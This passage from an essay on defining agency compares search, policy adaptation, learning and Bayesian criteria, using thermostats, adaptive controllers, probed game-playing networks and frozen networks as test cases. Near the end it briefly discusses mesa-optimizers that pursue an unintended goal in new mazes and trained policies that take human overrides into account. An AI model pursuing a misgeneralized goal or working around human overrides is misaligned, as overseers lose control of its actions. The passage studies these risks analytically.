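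Next, they tried to change the network's plan. They designed levels where the network normally took a short route instead of a long one. They then added activity to the network that the probes decoded as "never" on the short route and as pointing towards the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with directions taken from untrained probes.

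| Success rate (per cent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, untrained probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation. Over these rounds, its plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did, whereas a fixed table would gain nothing from the pause. During training, the network began to solve more levels with this extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

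Bush and colleagues think the network's method strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, extending several routes at once. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and being influenced by them. The interventions are good evidence that the plans influence the network, but the evidence that it evaluates them consists of examples. In one, the network seems to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the probes found routes but no score that the network used to rank them.

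So this network probably searches in the ordinary sense, and may do so in the strict sense. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. In 2026, Arghal and colleagues read plans out of a language model, which suggests that planning isn't limited to networks trained on a single game, although that model was also navigating a grid.

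## Whether adapting a policy differs from following a longer one

The causal definition excludes the thermostat because the thermostat's policy stays the same when the heater's effects change. This criterion assumes that people can distinguish a system that changes its policy from one that follows a single, more complicated policy. Control engineers had trouble with this distinction long before anyone applied it to agency.

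An *adaptive controller* has adjustable parameters and a mechanism that adjusts them while it runs. If y is the latest measurement, u is the controller's output and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, two equations describe it:

u = f(y, θ)
new θ = g(θ, y, u)

The first equation gives the current policy and the second revises it, but f and g never change. Together they form one function that takes (y, θ) and returns (u, new θ), and this function is as fixed as the rule "on if below 20". The only difference is that a device following the combined function has a memory, so its output depends on earlier readings as well as the latest one.

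The same construction works for anything that learns. In Q-learning, θ is the table of estimates and g is the formula that corrects them. For a mouse, θ would be the state of its brain and g would be the laws governing how that state changes. Orseau and colleagues' definition of a policy lets the next action depend on the whole history, so under that definition a mouse that discovers where the cheese has gone has the same policy before and after.

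So whether a policy has changed depends on whether we count θ as part of the policy or as something the policy responds to. Engineers usually decide by how fast θ changes. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Feedback Control*, treats adaptive control as a special kind of nonlinear feedback in which some states change more slowly than others, and engineers regard the slow ones as parameters.

Separating parameters from states is a useful convention. Even a simple process with two states and four unknown parameters can lead to a combined system of ten equations, as Åström showed in *Adaptive Control* (1989). If the parameters change slowly enough, an engineer can treat them as constants while working out the average behavior of everything else, then use those averages to work out how the parameters drift. But the engineer can set the speed of adjustment to any positive value, and there is no particular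 speed at which a parameter becomes an ordinary state.

### A controller that settles on the right amount of heat

The difficulty arises even with one of the most common devices in industry. The heater with a dimmer adds 1.5u degrees per step at power u, but suppose its controller has no record of the 0.5 degrees that the room loses at each step. If the controller set the power in proportion to the current error, it would supply no heat at exactly 20 degrees, so it could offset the steady loss only by keeping the room slightly too cold.

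Engineers solve this problem with *integral action*. The controller keeps a running total of past errors and adds it to the output. Writing e for the error (20 minus the temperature) and z for the stored term, one such controller is:

u = (4/3)e + z
new z = z + (2/3)e

The room has been steady at 20 degrees for some time when someone opens a window, which raises the heat loss to 0.9 degrees per step.

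| Step | Heat loss | Temperature at the start | Stored term z | Power | Temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 0.333 | 0.867 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 20.0 |

The stored term is now 0.6, and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, the new loss. Has the controller learned the loss?

This view has some merit. The number came from the controller's own errors, it persists after the error has gone, and it is why the room is now at 20. Someone who knew the heater's strength could calculate the heat loss from it. The rule connecting temperature to power has also changed, from (4/3)e + 0.333 to (4/3)e + 0.6, so a modeller who counts z as part of the policy has to say that the policy has changed.

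But z tracks the power needed to hold the room steady, which depends on the heater as well as the loss. A loss of 0.6 with a heater that adds only 1.0 degree at full power would also bring z to 0.6. And the controller can only add this number to the output. If somebody reverses the heater so that it cools the room, z grows as the room gets colder, which raises the output and cools the room further. I think the controller has learned one fact about the room in a weak sense, and that engineers are reasonable not to call it adaptive on that account. Anyone who defines agency as requiring learning still has to explain why this doesn't count.

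### How control theorists define adaptive control

Lotfi Zadeh's proposal avoids the question of what happens inside. Zadeh (1963), in *On the definition of adaptivity*, defines adaptivity relative to two things: a family of conditions, Γ, and a standard of acceptable performance, W. If P(γ) is the system's performance under condition γ, the system is adaptive with respect to Γ and W if:

P(γ) is in W, for every γ in Γ

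If Γ is all starting temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees, and W requires the room to be within one degree of 20 after thirty steps, then the ordinary thermostat is adaptive. It is no longer adaptive if Γ also includes the reversed heater. The definition does not require the policy to change, so a fixed rule that copes with everything in Γ qualifies just as a rule that learns does.

*Adaptive Control Theory*, an early encyclopaedia article, tries to add the missing structure by describing an adaptive controller as having two levels. The lower level carries out a policy, and the upper level selects that policy from an allowed set. The article concedes that whether a controller counts as adaptive depends on the set. If the allowed policies are constant outputs, even a simple servo (a motor that corrects its own position) is adaptive, since it keeps switching between them. By the same reasoning,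 the thermostat adapts by selecting between "always on" and "always off". So an adaptive controller can be redescribed as one that follows a fixed rule, and vice versa. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem to the same effect.

The article does not treat this as a problem. It predicts that today's adaptive controllers will become ordinary control policies, and says that well-defined procedures can determine how adaptive a controller is once people agree on the classes of policies and tasks. One of its examples closely resembles the reversed heater. If an experimenter reverses the sign of a servo's input, the servo's corrections increase the error and it oscillates. After the same reversal, a human operator tracking a target reverses his own output in less than half a second.

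*Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* reports a further definition, which requires an adaptive controller to use information that becomes available only after it starts running, as well as what its designer knew beforehand. Every thermostat reading is such information, so to exclude the thermostat, the definition would have to require information about how the room works, as opposed to how warm it is. The stored term z contains a bit of both.

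The article's classification of behaviour over repeated tasks is more helpful. A controller is *potentially adaptive* to a set of tasks if it would learn to perform any one of them satisfactorily with enough repetition. This is a weak condition, which the article compares to a shoe adapting to the shape of a foot. A controller is *compatibly adaptive* if it keeps that ability after any sequence of the tasks, which a shoe does not. It is *jointly adaptive* if adapting to one task leaves it adapted to all of them at once. A controller can satisfy these definitions trivially by being good at every task from the start, in which case the article calls it "just a very good, but static, controller".

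It reports a test for learning, suggested in 1959, that is meant to exclude such cases. The experimenter picks two tasks that no system could be adapted to at the same time, and requires the system to be able to adapt to each. The normal heater and the reversed one are nearly such a pair. At 19 degrees the first calls for heating and the second for waiting, so no rule that depends only on the current temperature can work for both.

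### A thermostat that inverts its own rule

A device that meets the policy adaptation criterion is easy to build. It is an ordinary thermostat with a counter and a flag that is either up or down. The device runs the heater if the room is below 20 degrees or the flag is up, but not both. Whenever the error has grown for three steps in a row, it flips the flag and resets the counter.

This is the usual rule when the flag is down and the opposite rule, "on if 20 or above", when it is up. Now somebody reverses the heater, so that each step with it on lowers the temperature by 1.0 degree and each step with it off raises it by 0.5. Both devices start at 19 degrees with the flag down.

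| Step | Simple thermostat | Temperature at the end | Self-inverting thermostat | Temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 18 | on | 18 |
| 2 | on | 17 | on | 17 |
| 3 | on | 16 | on, then inverts | 16 |
| 4 | on | 15 | off | 16.5 |
| 5 | on | 14 | off | 17 |
| 11 | on | 8 | off | 20 |
| 12 | on | 7 | on | 19 |
| 13 | on | 6 | off | 19.5 |
| 14 | on | 5 | off | 20 |

With the simple thermostat, the temperature runs away. With the other device, the room falls to 16, the device inverts its response, and the temperature then stays between 19 and 20 for as long as the heater is reversed. If somebody repairs the heater when the room is at 20, the temperature rises to 23, the flag drops, and the room cools again. The device can therefore keep adapting each time the heater is reversed or repaired, indefinitely, as the 1959 test requires.

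Hardly anyone will think that adding a flag and a counter makes the thermostat an agent, because the rule for when to invert its original rule is as fixed as the original.

A defender of the causal definition could object that the self-inverting thermostat responds to growing errors whatever their cause, so it only appears to adapt to the effects of its actions. Suppose the heater is normal, the room is at 19.5 degrees, and an open window cools the room by an extra 1.5 degrees per step. The room now loses 0.5 degrees per step with the heater on and 2.0 with it off. The simple thermostat heats throughout, and the room is at 16.5 degrees after six steps. The self-inverting one heats for three steps, then wrongly inverts its rule and waits for three, which takes the room to 12. It also keeps flipping its flag in a cooling room when the heater is disconnected, though neither setting makes any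 difference. Kenton and colleagues require the response to stop when a system's actions have no effects, so a strict experimenter could judge that the device fails their definition.

That objection is correct about this device, but it isn't enough to defend the threshold, because a slightly better device avoids it. Suppose the thermostat occasionally heats for one step, waits for one step, and compares the two changes in temperature. If heating left the room warmer than waiting would have, the thermostat uses the normal rule. If heating left the room colder, it uses the inverted rule, and if there was no difference, it keeps its current rule. In the draughty room it compares −0.5 with −2.0 and keeps heating. With the heater disconnected, the two changes are equal and the rule stays the same. This device responds to what its heater does and needs to remember only a couple of numbers.

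### Machines that find a setting nobody chose

Perhaps the problem is that the designer supplied the answer. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, that had to find its own. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose displacement sent a current to all four units, including its own. In each unit, a switch with 25 positions set the strength and direction of some of these currents, using values Ashby had picked at random. If a magnet strayed outside its limits, its switch stepped to the next position and kept stepping until the magnet stayed within them. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations.

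When an experimenter reversed one of the connections, the magnets swung to their limits and the switches stepped until the machine reached a combination that was stable with the reversed connection. Ashby had not worked out which combination that would be. *Adaptive Control Theory* cites his work for controllers that change policy at random until one is satisfactory. It calls this process evolutionary and distinguishes these controllers from ones that choose the next policy by a definite rule based on how past policies performed.

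The homeostat tries its options on the real magnets without comparing them first, so it fails the requirement of internal search. It does better than the self-inverting thermostat by the standard of policy change, but the larger-state construction applies to it too. The switch positions are part of θ, the stepping mechanism is g, and the wiring that implements g never changes. Ashby chose the homeostat's list of options and its limits, just as the self-inverting thermostat's designer chose a list of two, so if the difference between the devices matters, it is a difference in the length of the list.

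Roger Nussbaum's controller needs no list. In *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983), he considered a quantity x that has to be brought to zero and that changes according to:

dx/dt = ax + bu

Here a is positive, so x grows if left alone, and b says how the controller's output u affects it. The controller's designer knows neither number, and in particular doesn't know whether b is positive or negative. The engineer Stephen Morse had conjectured that no controller with a single adjustable quantity could cope with this. A later version of Nussbaum's counterexample is simpler than his own:

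u = k² cos(k) × x
dk/dt = x²

The adjustable quantity k can only rise, and it rises for as long as x is not zero. As it does, k² cos(k) swings between positive and negative, further each time, so the controller pushes one way and then the other with increasing force. To see why this must work, start k at zero and write x² in terms of k:

x² = x₀² + 2ak + 2b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

The part in brackets also swings between positive and negative by growing amounts, and eventually outweighs everything else. So whatever the sign of b, the right-hand side falls to zero at some value of k. Since x² cannot be negative, k cannot pass that value. It levels off there, and x goes to zero.

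The method is crude in that x grows before it falls. With a = 1, b = 1 and x starting at 1, x rises to about 2.3 before falling, and k stops at 2.80. With b = −1, x rises to about 7.1 because the controller spends longer pushing the wrong way, and k stops at 6.13. Brogliato (1992) calls this violent early behaviour the main drawback of such schemes. Nikitin and Pratzel-Wolters (1991), in *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive stabilizers*, say that the controllers in this line of work combine a rising gain with some form of switching.

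Two short equations therefore work for every positive a and every nonzero b, with no estimate of either number and no plan. A device that follows them handles infinitely many combinations of a and b, yet it doesn't seem to be much more of an agent than the self-inverting thermostat. This is a problem for the view that the thermostat fails to be an agent because it handles only one fault.

### Frozen networks that adapt

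The distinction between a policy and its parameters causes the opposite problem with neural networks. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with memory on many different gambling problems, in which it repeatedly chose between options that paid out at unknown rates. At each choice, the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as inputs. The researchers then froze its parameters and gave it new problems. The frozen network still tried out the options and came to favour the better one.

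The network's parameters stayed the same while its internal activity changed, carrying information from one choice to the next, much as z carries information about the heat loss. Language models adapt in a similar way when somebody puts instructions or examples in the prompt. If a person tells a capable model that the heater's wires are crossed, it can reverse its advice in the next sentence without any change to its parameters.

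By the usual definition, these networks are frozen policies. Whether they adapt depends on how long a round is. If each choice is a round, the network's rule for choosing changes in the right way between the first round and the fiftieth. If each whole problem is a round, the network starts every round with the same policy and carries nothing it has learned into the next. Kenton and colleagues allow for the first reading. On that reading, "its parameters no longer change" is a poor reason for denying that a trained network is an agent, because it concerns where the system stores what it has found out, and a thermostat's flag is no better a place for that than a network's activity.

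Conversely, some industrial controllers adapt once and then stop. They run a short experiment on the process, set their own parameters and keep them fixed. Åström observed in 1989 that this automatic tuning is often sufficient, and that true adaptation is not always needed. It would be odd if a controller's status as an agent depended on whether an engineer had left the tuning switched on.

### How many changes, and of what kind

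The best reply to these devices is to accept that they adapt and compare how much. The self-inverting thermostat copes with one reversal, but it does not adjust if the owner now wants the room at 15 degrees, the heater starts to act ten steps late, or somebody installs a second heater. A mouse copes with moved cheese, blocked passages, new smells and many other changes that nobody listed in advance. The larger-state construction does not undermine this reply, because even if both follow fixed rules over a larger state, the mouse's rule still succeeds across a far wider range of conditions.

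The range has to consist of conditions that test for adaptation. An ordinary thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees whether each step of heating adds 0.2 degrees or 2, so it succeeds across a range of effects without adapting to any of them. Åström argues in a 1985 paper, also called *Adaptive Control*, that monitoring a system's responses and modifying the control law can deal with uncertainties that strong fixed feedback cannot. It is therefore natural to count conditions that call for different responses to the same current reading, as in the 1959 test.

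Counting conditions is still not enough, because Nussbaum's controller has infinitely many and would rank above the mouse. The controller's conditions are all versions of one equation and the mouse's are more varied, but using that difference requires deciding how much each kind of variety should count.

A controller's range is also hard to judge from its design. Åström compares two well-known rules for adjusting a single gain whose correct value is 1. If the designer's model of the process is exact, the second rule is stable however fast it adjusts, while the first can become unstable. But when he adds a small lag that the model leaves out, the second rule copes with fewer of the conditions it is likely to meet. When the input signal oscillates at a frequency of 3.9, the gain settles at 1.059 under the first rule and 21.5 under the second. At 4.1, it settles at 1.066 under the first rule,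 and the second is unstable.

Two theorems strengthen the reply by showing that the right kind of breadth requires knowledge. The first, from Richens and Everitt (2024), links robust generalisation to causal models. It concerns a system that makes good decisions under a very wide set of changes to its environment, including random mixtures of changes. For almost all environments, someone who knew which decisions the system would make under each change could reconstruct the causal structure and the probabilities of everything relevant to its success.

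The central trick can be illustrated with a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability r, which the experimenter doesn't know. She tells the mouse that with probability m she will put the cheese on the left, and otherwise will leave it where it is. Going right then succeeds with probability (1 − m)r, so a mouse that chooses well goes right as long as this is more than one half. She raises m until the mouse switches to the left. If this happens at m = 0.375, then 0.625 × r = 0.5, so r is 0.8. The mouse's choices thus reveal one probability, and with enough different changes they would reveal the rest.

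If the system's decisions are good but not perfect, the reconstructed model is approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the decisions get worse. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out nearly optimal decisions under all those changes. So a system that adapts this widely has, in effect, learned a causal model, wherever that model is stored. The theorem applies whether one calls the system a learner or a long fixed rule.

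It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a bet on where the cheese is. This limitation matters for the thermostat because a heater changes the temperature that the controller regulates.

The second theorem, which Richens and colleagues proved in 2025, does cover actions with lasting effects. The environment stays the same and the goals vary, each made up of up to n simpler goals in sequence. If a system achieves each goal with nearly the highest possible probability, its choices approximately determine the probability of every outcome of every action.

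Suppose an unreliable heater warms the room on 70 per cent of attempts. An experimenter asks the system to try it ten times, and to indicate by its first move whether it is aiming for more than six successes or at most six. The probability of more than six is 0.65, so a good system aims for that. When she raises the dividing line to seven, the probability of exceeding it is only 0.38, so the system switches to aiming for at most seven. She can infer from this that the heater's reliability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, the same method narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. Longer goals give better estimates, but the theorem guarantees nothing if the system pursues only immediate outcomes.

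A thermostat with a dial also accepts many goals, but none of them makes its choices depend on how reliable its heater is. The self-inverting thermostat reveals slightly more, since its flag shows which way the heater works, and this one bit of a causal model seems about the right amount to attribute to it.

Neither theorem quite describes the reversed heater, because actions don't affect the environment in the first and the environment never changes in the second. Together they make it plausible that anything able to cope with a wide range of reversals, delays and new goals must contain a lot of information about how its actions work. But the theorems don't show that having this information is enough to make something an agent, and they give no threshold at which a model appears. The model they guarantee improves gradually as the system handles more changes, longer goals or both with fewer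 mistakes.

This turns the threshold into a scale, and the people who proposed the threshold can probably accept that. The simple thermostat is at the bottom, and the thermostat with a flag is just above it, which is more sensible than putting it alongside the mouse. But anyone who uses the scale has to choose the family of changes, as Zadeh said in 1963, and a developer who wants a yes or no about a particular system must also choose a cut-off.

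## Whether the thresholds are principled or made to exclude the thermostat

It is easy to define agency to exclude the thermostat. We could define an agent as anything that corrects a quantity by feedback, except a device that controls temperature. This definition is precise and gives the answer most people want, but it also admits the float valve in a toilet cistern, which regulates water level as the thermostat regulates temperature. Nobody proposes this definition, but a sceptic may still suspect that internal search, policy adaptation and learning were chosen as criteria just as arbitrarily, though less openly, because thermostats happen to lack them.

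### Fish, whales and grue

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed standards for judging definitions like these. They apply to *explication*, which De Benedetto (2023), following Carnap, describes as turning an inexact everyday concept into a more exact one. Brun (2016) calls it re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters, and also be exact, fruitful and simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity only decides between candidates that meet the other requirements.

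In Carnap's best-known example, people once counted whales as fish because they live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out, because the remaining animals have more in common and more generalizations are true of them. The new concept differs a little from the old one but is much more fruitful, and Carnap allowed considerable differences between old and new concepts.

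By these standards, it is acceptable to want to exclude the thermostat. The common judgement that it isn't an agent is part of the everyday concept, so the similarity standard gives that judgement some weight. But a definition that only matches this judgement isn't fruitful. If we learn that a device is an "agent" under the definition with the exception for temperature, we can conclude only that it uses feedback to control something other than temperature.

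The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the wording of a definition doesn't reveal whether it is artificial. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but somebody who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". By the same reasoning, neither a clumsy statement nor a short word like "search" shows whether a threshold is artificial. It matters more whether findings about some systems above the threshold also hold for the others.

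Two further tests are useful. One is independent motivation, or whether someone who had never thought about thermostats would have a reason to draw the line. The other is harmless redescription, which means changing how a system is described without changing the system, the experiment or the range of conditions. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit is harmless in this sense, and no verdict about agency should depend on it. Some of the changes of frame that Abel and colleagues discuss are not harmless. If one observer alters the heater before anybody builds the thermostat and another alters it afterwards, they have run different experiments, so their answers may differ.

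### Eight systems and four criteria

The next table applies the four criteria to the same eight systems. Bold type marks verdicts that a criterion's proponents state themselves about the system or its class, and the other verdicts follow from their definitions. The searching controller compares heating schedules using a fixed model, and its stored-table version looks up the same settings. The Go network is AlphaGo's policy network without the search, and the learner is a Q-learning program.

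| System | Internal search | Goal predicts better than rule | Policy adaptation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | **no** | even odds at most | no | no |
| Simple thermostat | no | **undecided** | **no** | no |
| Self-inverting thermostat | no | probably | yes, to one change | barely |
| Searching controller | **yes** | undecided | no | **no** |
| Stored-table version | no | undecided | no | no |
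| Frozen Go network | unclear | **yes** | **not in general** | **no** (Kosoy), yes (Butlin) |
| Learner in training | **yes** | yes, once it does well | **yes** | **yes** |
| Adult human | **yes** | yes | **yes** | yes |

Butlin's "yes" for the Go network assumes that the network learned from rewards and didn't only copy other players. The self-inverting thermostat here is the improved version, which compares the effects of heating and waiting before inverting its rule.

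Its "probably" in the second column comes from a short calculation with Orseau and colleagues' method. When an observer gave equal weight to four rules and four goals, the simple thermostat's probability of agency was exactly one half. Suppose that the record now covers both a normal heater and a reversed one, with ten cold and ten warm readings for each. A rule has to specify a setting for each of these four situations, so there are 16 rules. There are still only four goals, because the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees already implies what to do with either heater (assuming an agent would know which one it had). Two of the 16 rules and two of the four goals fit the self-inverting thermostat's behaviour equally well, if we ignore any mistakes it makes before each inversion. In each case these are the correct one and its exact opposite. The probability of agency is therefore:

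(2/4) / (2/4 + 2/16) = 0.8

For the simple thermostat, the same record gives a probability of less than one in a billion. The thermostat heats a cold room with both heaters, and one of the rules predicts this perfectly, while none of the goals does.

The best defence of the Bayesian comparison is probably that every new kind of condition multiplies the number of possible rules but leaves the number of goals the same. A goal is therefore a better explanation of a system that does well across many conditions. This also means the Bayesian comparison and policy adaptation can agree about thermostats, provided the record includes the right experiments.

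### Where the verdicts conflict

The adult human and the successful learner pass all four tests, and the bottle cap passes none. For any two of the tests, at least one of the other systems gets different results.

The searching controller meets the search criterion but not the policy adaptation criterion, and the self-inverting thermostat does the reverse. If somebody reverses the heater when the room is at 18 degrees, the searching controller predicts that heating will bring the room to 19, but the room goes to 17. The controller then plans again with the same false model and heats again. The self-inverting thermostat soon recovers from the same change. To save fuel, an engineer can add a penalty of 7 points for every step of heating to the searching controller's objective, and from 18 degrees it will then choose on, off, off instead of on, on, off. The self-inverting thermostat has no objective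 that she could change in this way. Each device can handle a change that the other can't, so neither criterion is a stricter version of the other.

Someone might therefore require both, which would exclude the two devices and keep the human. But adding requirements until only the desired cases remain is also how people would rig a definition, so the combination needs its own justification.

The search criterion distinguishes between the two controllers with the same behaviour, while the Bayesian comparison does not. Abel and colleagues mention the neuroscientist David Marr's proposal to study a process such as vision at three levels: roughly, the problem it solves (computational), the steps it uses to solve it (algorithmic) and the physical parts that carry out those steps (hardware). The searching controller and its stored-table version solve the same problem by different steps. Verdicts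 based on the problem and on the steps can both be correct, and they only seem to conflict because both use the word "agent".

The frozen Go network is a harder case. Orseau and colleagues say that it strongly invites the intentional stance ("it wants to win") even though it is purely reactive, while Kenton and colleagues say that most frozen policies are not agents. Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. The network would keep surrounding territory and lose. Both groups can accept this, and can also accept that the network plays to win under the usual rules. They disagree about whether its play under the new rules should affect whether we call it an agent.

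Supporters of the causal definition don't always apply it strictly. In their 2023 essay, MacDermott and colleagues list reinforcement learning policies among goal-directed agents, along with bacteria, football teams and governments. Three of them had co-written *Discovering Agents*, which excludes most such policies.

### Were they made for the thermostat?

The search criterion clearly has an independent motivation. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to distinguish what training optimizes a network to do from what the network itself optimizes for, if anything. Their examples of things that don't optimize are a bottle cap and, in general, networks that classify images. The criterion also excludes plants and simple guided missiles. This takes it further from ordinary use, but it also suggests that the criterion wasn't built around the thermostat, since a definition designed only to exclude thermostats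 would have no reason to exclude these too.

The search criterion is also fruitful if its main prediction is right. A system that searches computes its behaviour directly from its own objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar conditions. The criterion's weak point is exactness. Describing a hand-coded device differently doesn't change the verdict, since calling a thermostat's two settings "options" doesn't make the thermostat predict what either would do. But in a trained network, researchers first have to decide which patterns of activity count as candidates and which as scores, and the definition gives no method for deciding.

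Policy adaptation also has a motivation that doesn't depend on thermostats, and it is fruitful in Carnap's sense because its consequences extend well beyond them. On Kenton and colleagues' account, the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent fails when a mechanism is an agent's decision rule or affects which decision rule would be best. They expect such failures in sociological data and in data from reinforcement learning agents during training. The account also implies that a method for reading a system's incentives off a causal diagram is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision's responds to changes in the others.

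Redescription is a bigger problem for policy adaptation, because the self-inverting thermostat has changed its policy if its flag is a parameter but not if the flag is part of its memory. The best defence is to fix the length of a round before the experiment starts, which settles what counts as a mechanism, whatever people call it. The experimenter still has to choose that length, but the choice is part of the experiment, so everyone who runs the same experiment should get the same answer.

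The Bayesian comparison can hardly have been designed to exclude the thermostat, because it doesn't exclude it. Dennett's thermostat was one of its starting points, and Orseau and colleagues were content to leave it on the borderline. Their proposal to double the penalty on the length of a goal most resembles rigging, since they introduced it because otherwise everything might look like an agent. The method also fails the redescription test badly. The even odds for the simple thermostat came from four rules and four goals. An observer who considered 100 goals and used the original device mixture gave the same thermostat a probability of 0.10 after 20 observations, and dividing its readings into ten temperatures instead of two raised this to at least 0.98. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they offer a relative definition, as their title says, and that a probability should reflect what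 the observer assumes. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that whether a system passes a threshold such as 0.5 would depend on the observer as well as the system. They also note that it would be informative to compare their results with human judgements, so whether the measure matches ordinary use remains untested.

The requirement to learn is the criterion most closely connected to thermostats. Dretske contrasted them with a rat that learns to press a lever, and he may well have adjusted his account until it included the rat and excluded the thermostat. But his reason is general and also excludes a flowering plant. Kosoy reached the requirement by starting from complex environments rather than thermostats.

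Redescribing a system doesn't change whether it meets a requirement to have already learned, since new terms can't alter its history. People can include the designers' learning by treating the designers as part of the system, but then they are describing a larger system. Whether a system is able to learn does depend on the description, as it does with policy adaptation. The controller that stores a running total of its errors can be described as having learned the heat loss or as having merely updated its memory.

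The four criteria therefore look reasonably principled as they stand, but the additions needed to exclude improved thermostats are harder to defend. The device that compares two heater settings performs one bit of search, so it could be excluded by requiring at least two. The controller with eight schedules performs three bits, so excluding it too would mean requiring four. Nothing in particular changes between three bits and four, and the only reason to set the threshold there is to exclude a newly built device. The same objection applies to requiring a system to adapt to more than one change, then to more than two.

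Another of Carnap's examples suggests a better response. Science replaced the yes-or-no concept "warm" with temperature, which can be measured, so physicists don't need to decide where warmth begins. Researchers could likewise measure how much a system searches and how widely it adapts, without having to decide where agency begins. People would still choose cut-offs for particular decisions, much as someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees without claiming that rooms become warm at exactly that temperature.

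### Whether different purposes justify different lines

A person playing against the frozen Go network mainly wants to predict its next move. Assuming that it wants to win helps a great deal, and the network's inability to adjust to new rules doesn't matter for this purpose. The Bayesian comparison is a sensible criterion for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions. Its dependence on the observer is even an advantage, because people with different knowledge find different descriptions useful.

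Finding a system's incentives requires asking what would change its policy. One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a system whose choices a human can override. A decision-maker that can be overridden generally does worse if it ignores how the overriding works, so training that includes overrides may produce a policy that takes them into account. Once frozen, the policy won't respond to a new way of overriding it, but it may still reflect the old one. This is a good reason for Kenton and colleagues' view that, for detecting goal-directed behaviour, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system.

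A misplaced threshold can also be falsely reassuring. In Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example, a modeller who treats the actor's action as an ordinary variable would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. They say this conclusion is wrong in any practical sense, and it comes entirely from not marking the action as a decision.

A test for search would be more useful than a test for policy adaptation for predicting how a program will behave in new conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It might go to the blue door, or reliably to the red objects. If it searches for routes, it could be very good at reaching red objects even in mazes unlike any it has seen. It could do this without changing its policy, so a test for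 policy adaptation wouldn't reveal the problem. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure, though, whether search is necessary for coherent goals.

These tasks seem to justify different thresholds. A threshold for predicting behaviour, finding incentives or anticipating failures has to support general statements about how the members of its category behave, and people can check whether it does. Without this requirement, people could defend any threshold by inventing a purpose for it. For example, a shop that sells every kind of controller except thermostats could use the definition with the exception for temperature in its catalogue. Brun distinguishes re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes from re-engineering it for other purposes, and the catalogue's purpose is not theoretical, because its category supports no such general statements.

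### Whether one word should cover them all

"Agent" has a very wide range of meanings. Kenton and colleagues say that an account by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which lists self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, describes agency in a much stronger sense than they need. At the less demanding end, Demski suggests in *Selection vs Control* that somebody could invent a measure of "control power" that scores bottle caps very low and devices with complicated feedback high, even if they never search. MacDermott and colleagues don't use "agent" in the sense that includes a completely paralysed person, because they are interested in systems that act. That choice is reasonable for studying AI systems but would be a very bad one in medical ethics.

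A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary suggests calling the systems that pass the causal test "consequentialists" rather than agents, because he thinks most readers already have a favourite theory of agency and will have to resist it while they read. Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" partly to replace "optimization daemon", an older term whose anthropomorphic connotations they considered misleading.

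The best argument for keeping one word for all these properties is that they often occur together. People search, learn, adapt and pursue goals that others can use to predict them, and many animals do most of these things to some degree. Someone who discovers that an unfamiliar animal learns can reasonably expect it to have some of the other properties. But engineers can build each property separately, so the table includes a device that searches but can't adapt and another that adapts but doesn't search.

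Trained networks may resemble either animals or engineered controllers in this respect. Until researchers know which, calling all of them agents encourages bad inferences. If someone finds search inside a network and calls it an agent, others may expect it to detect when its controls are reversed, which the searching controller never does, however many schedules it compares.
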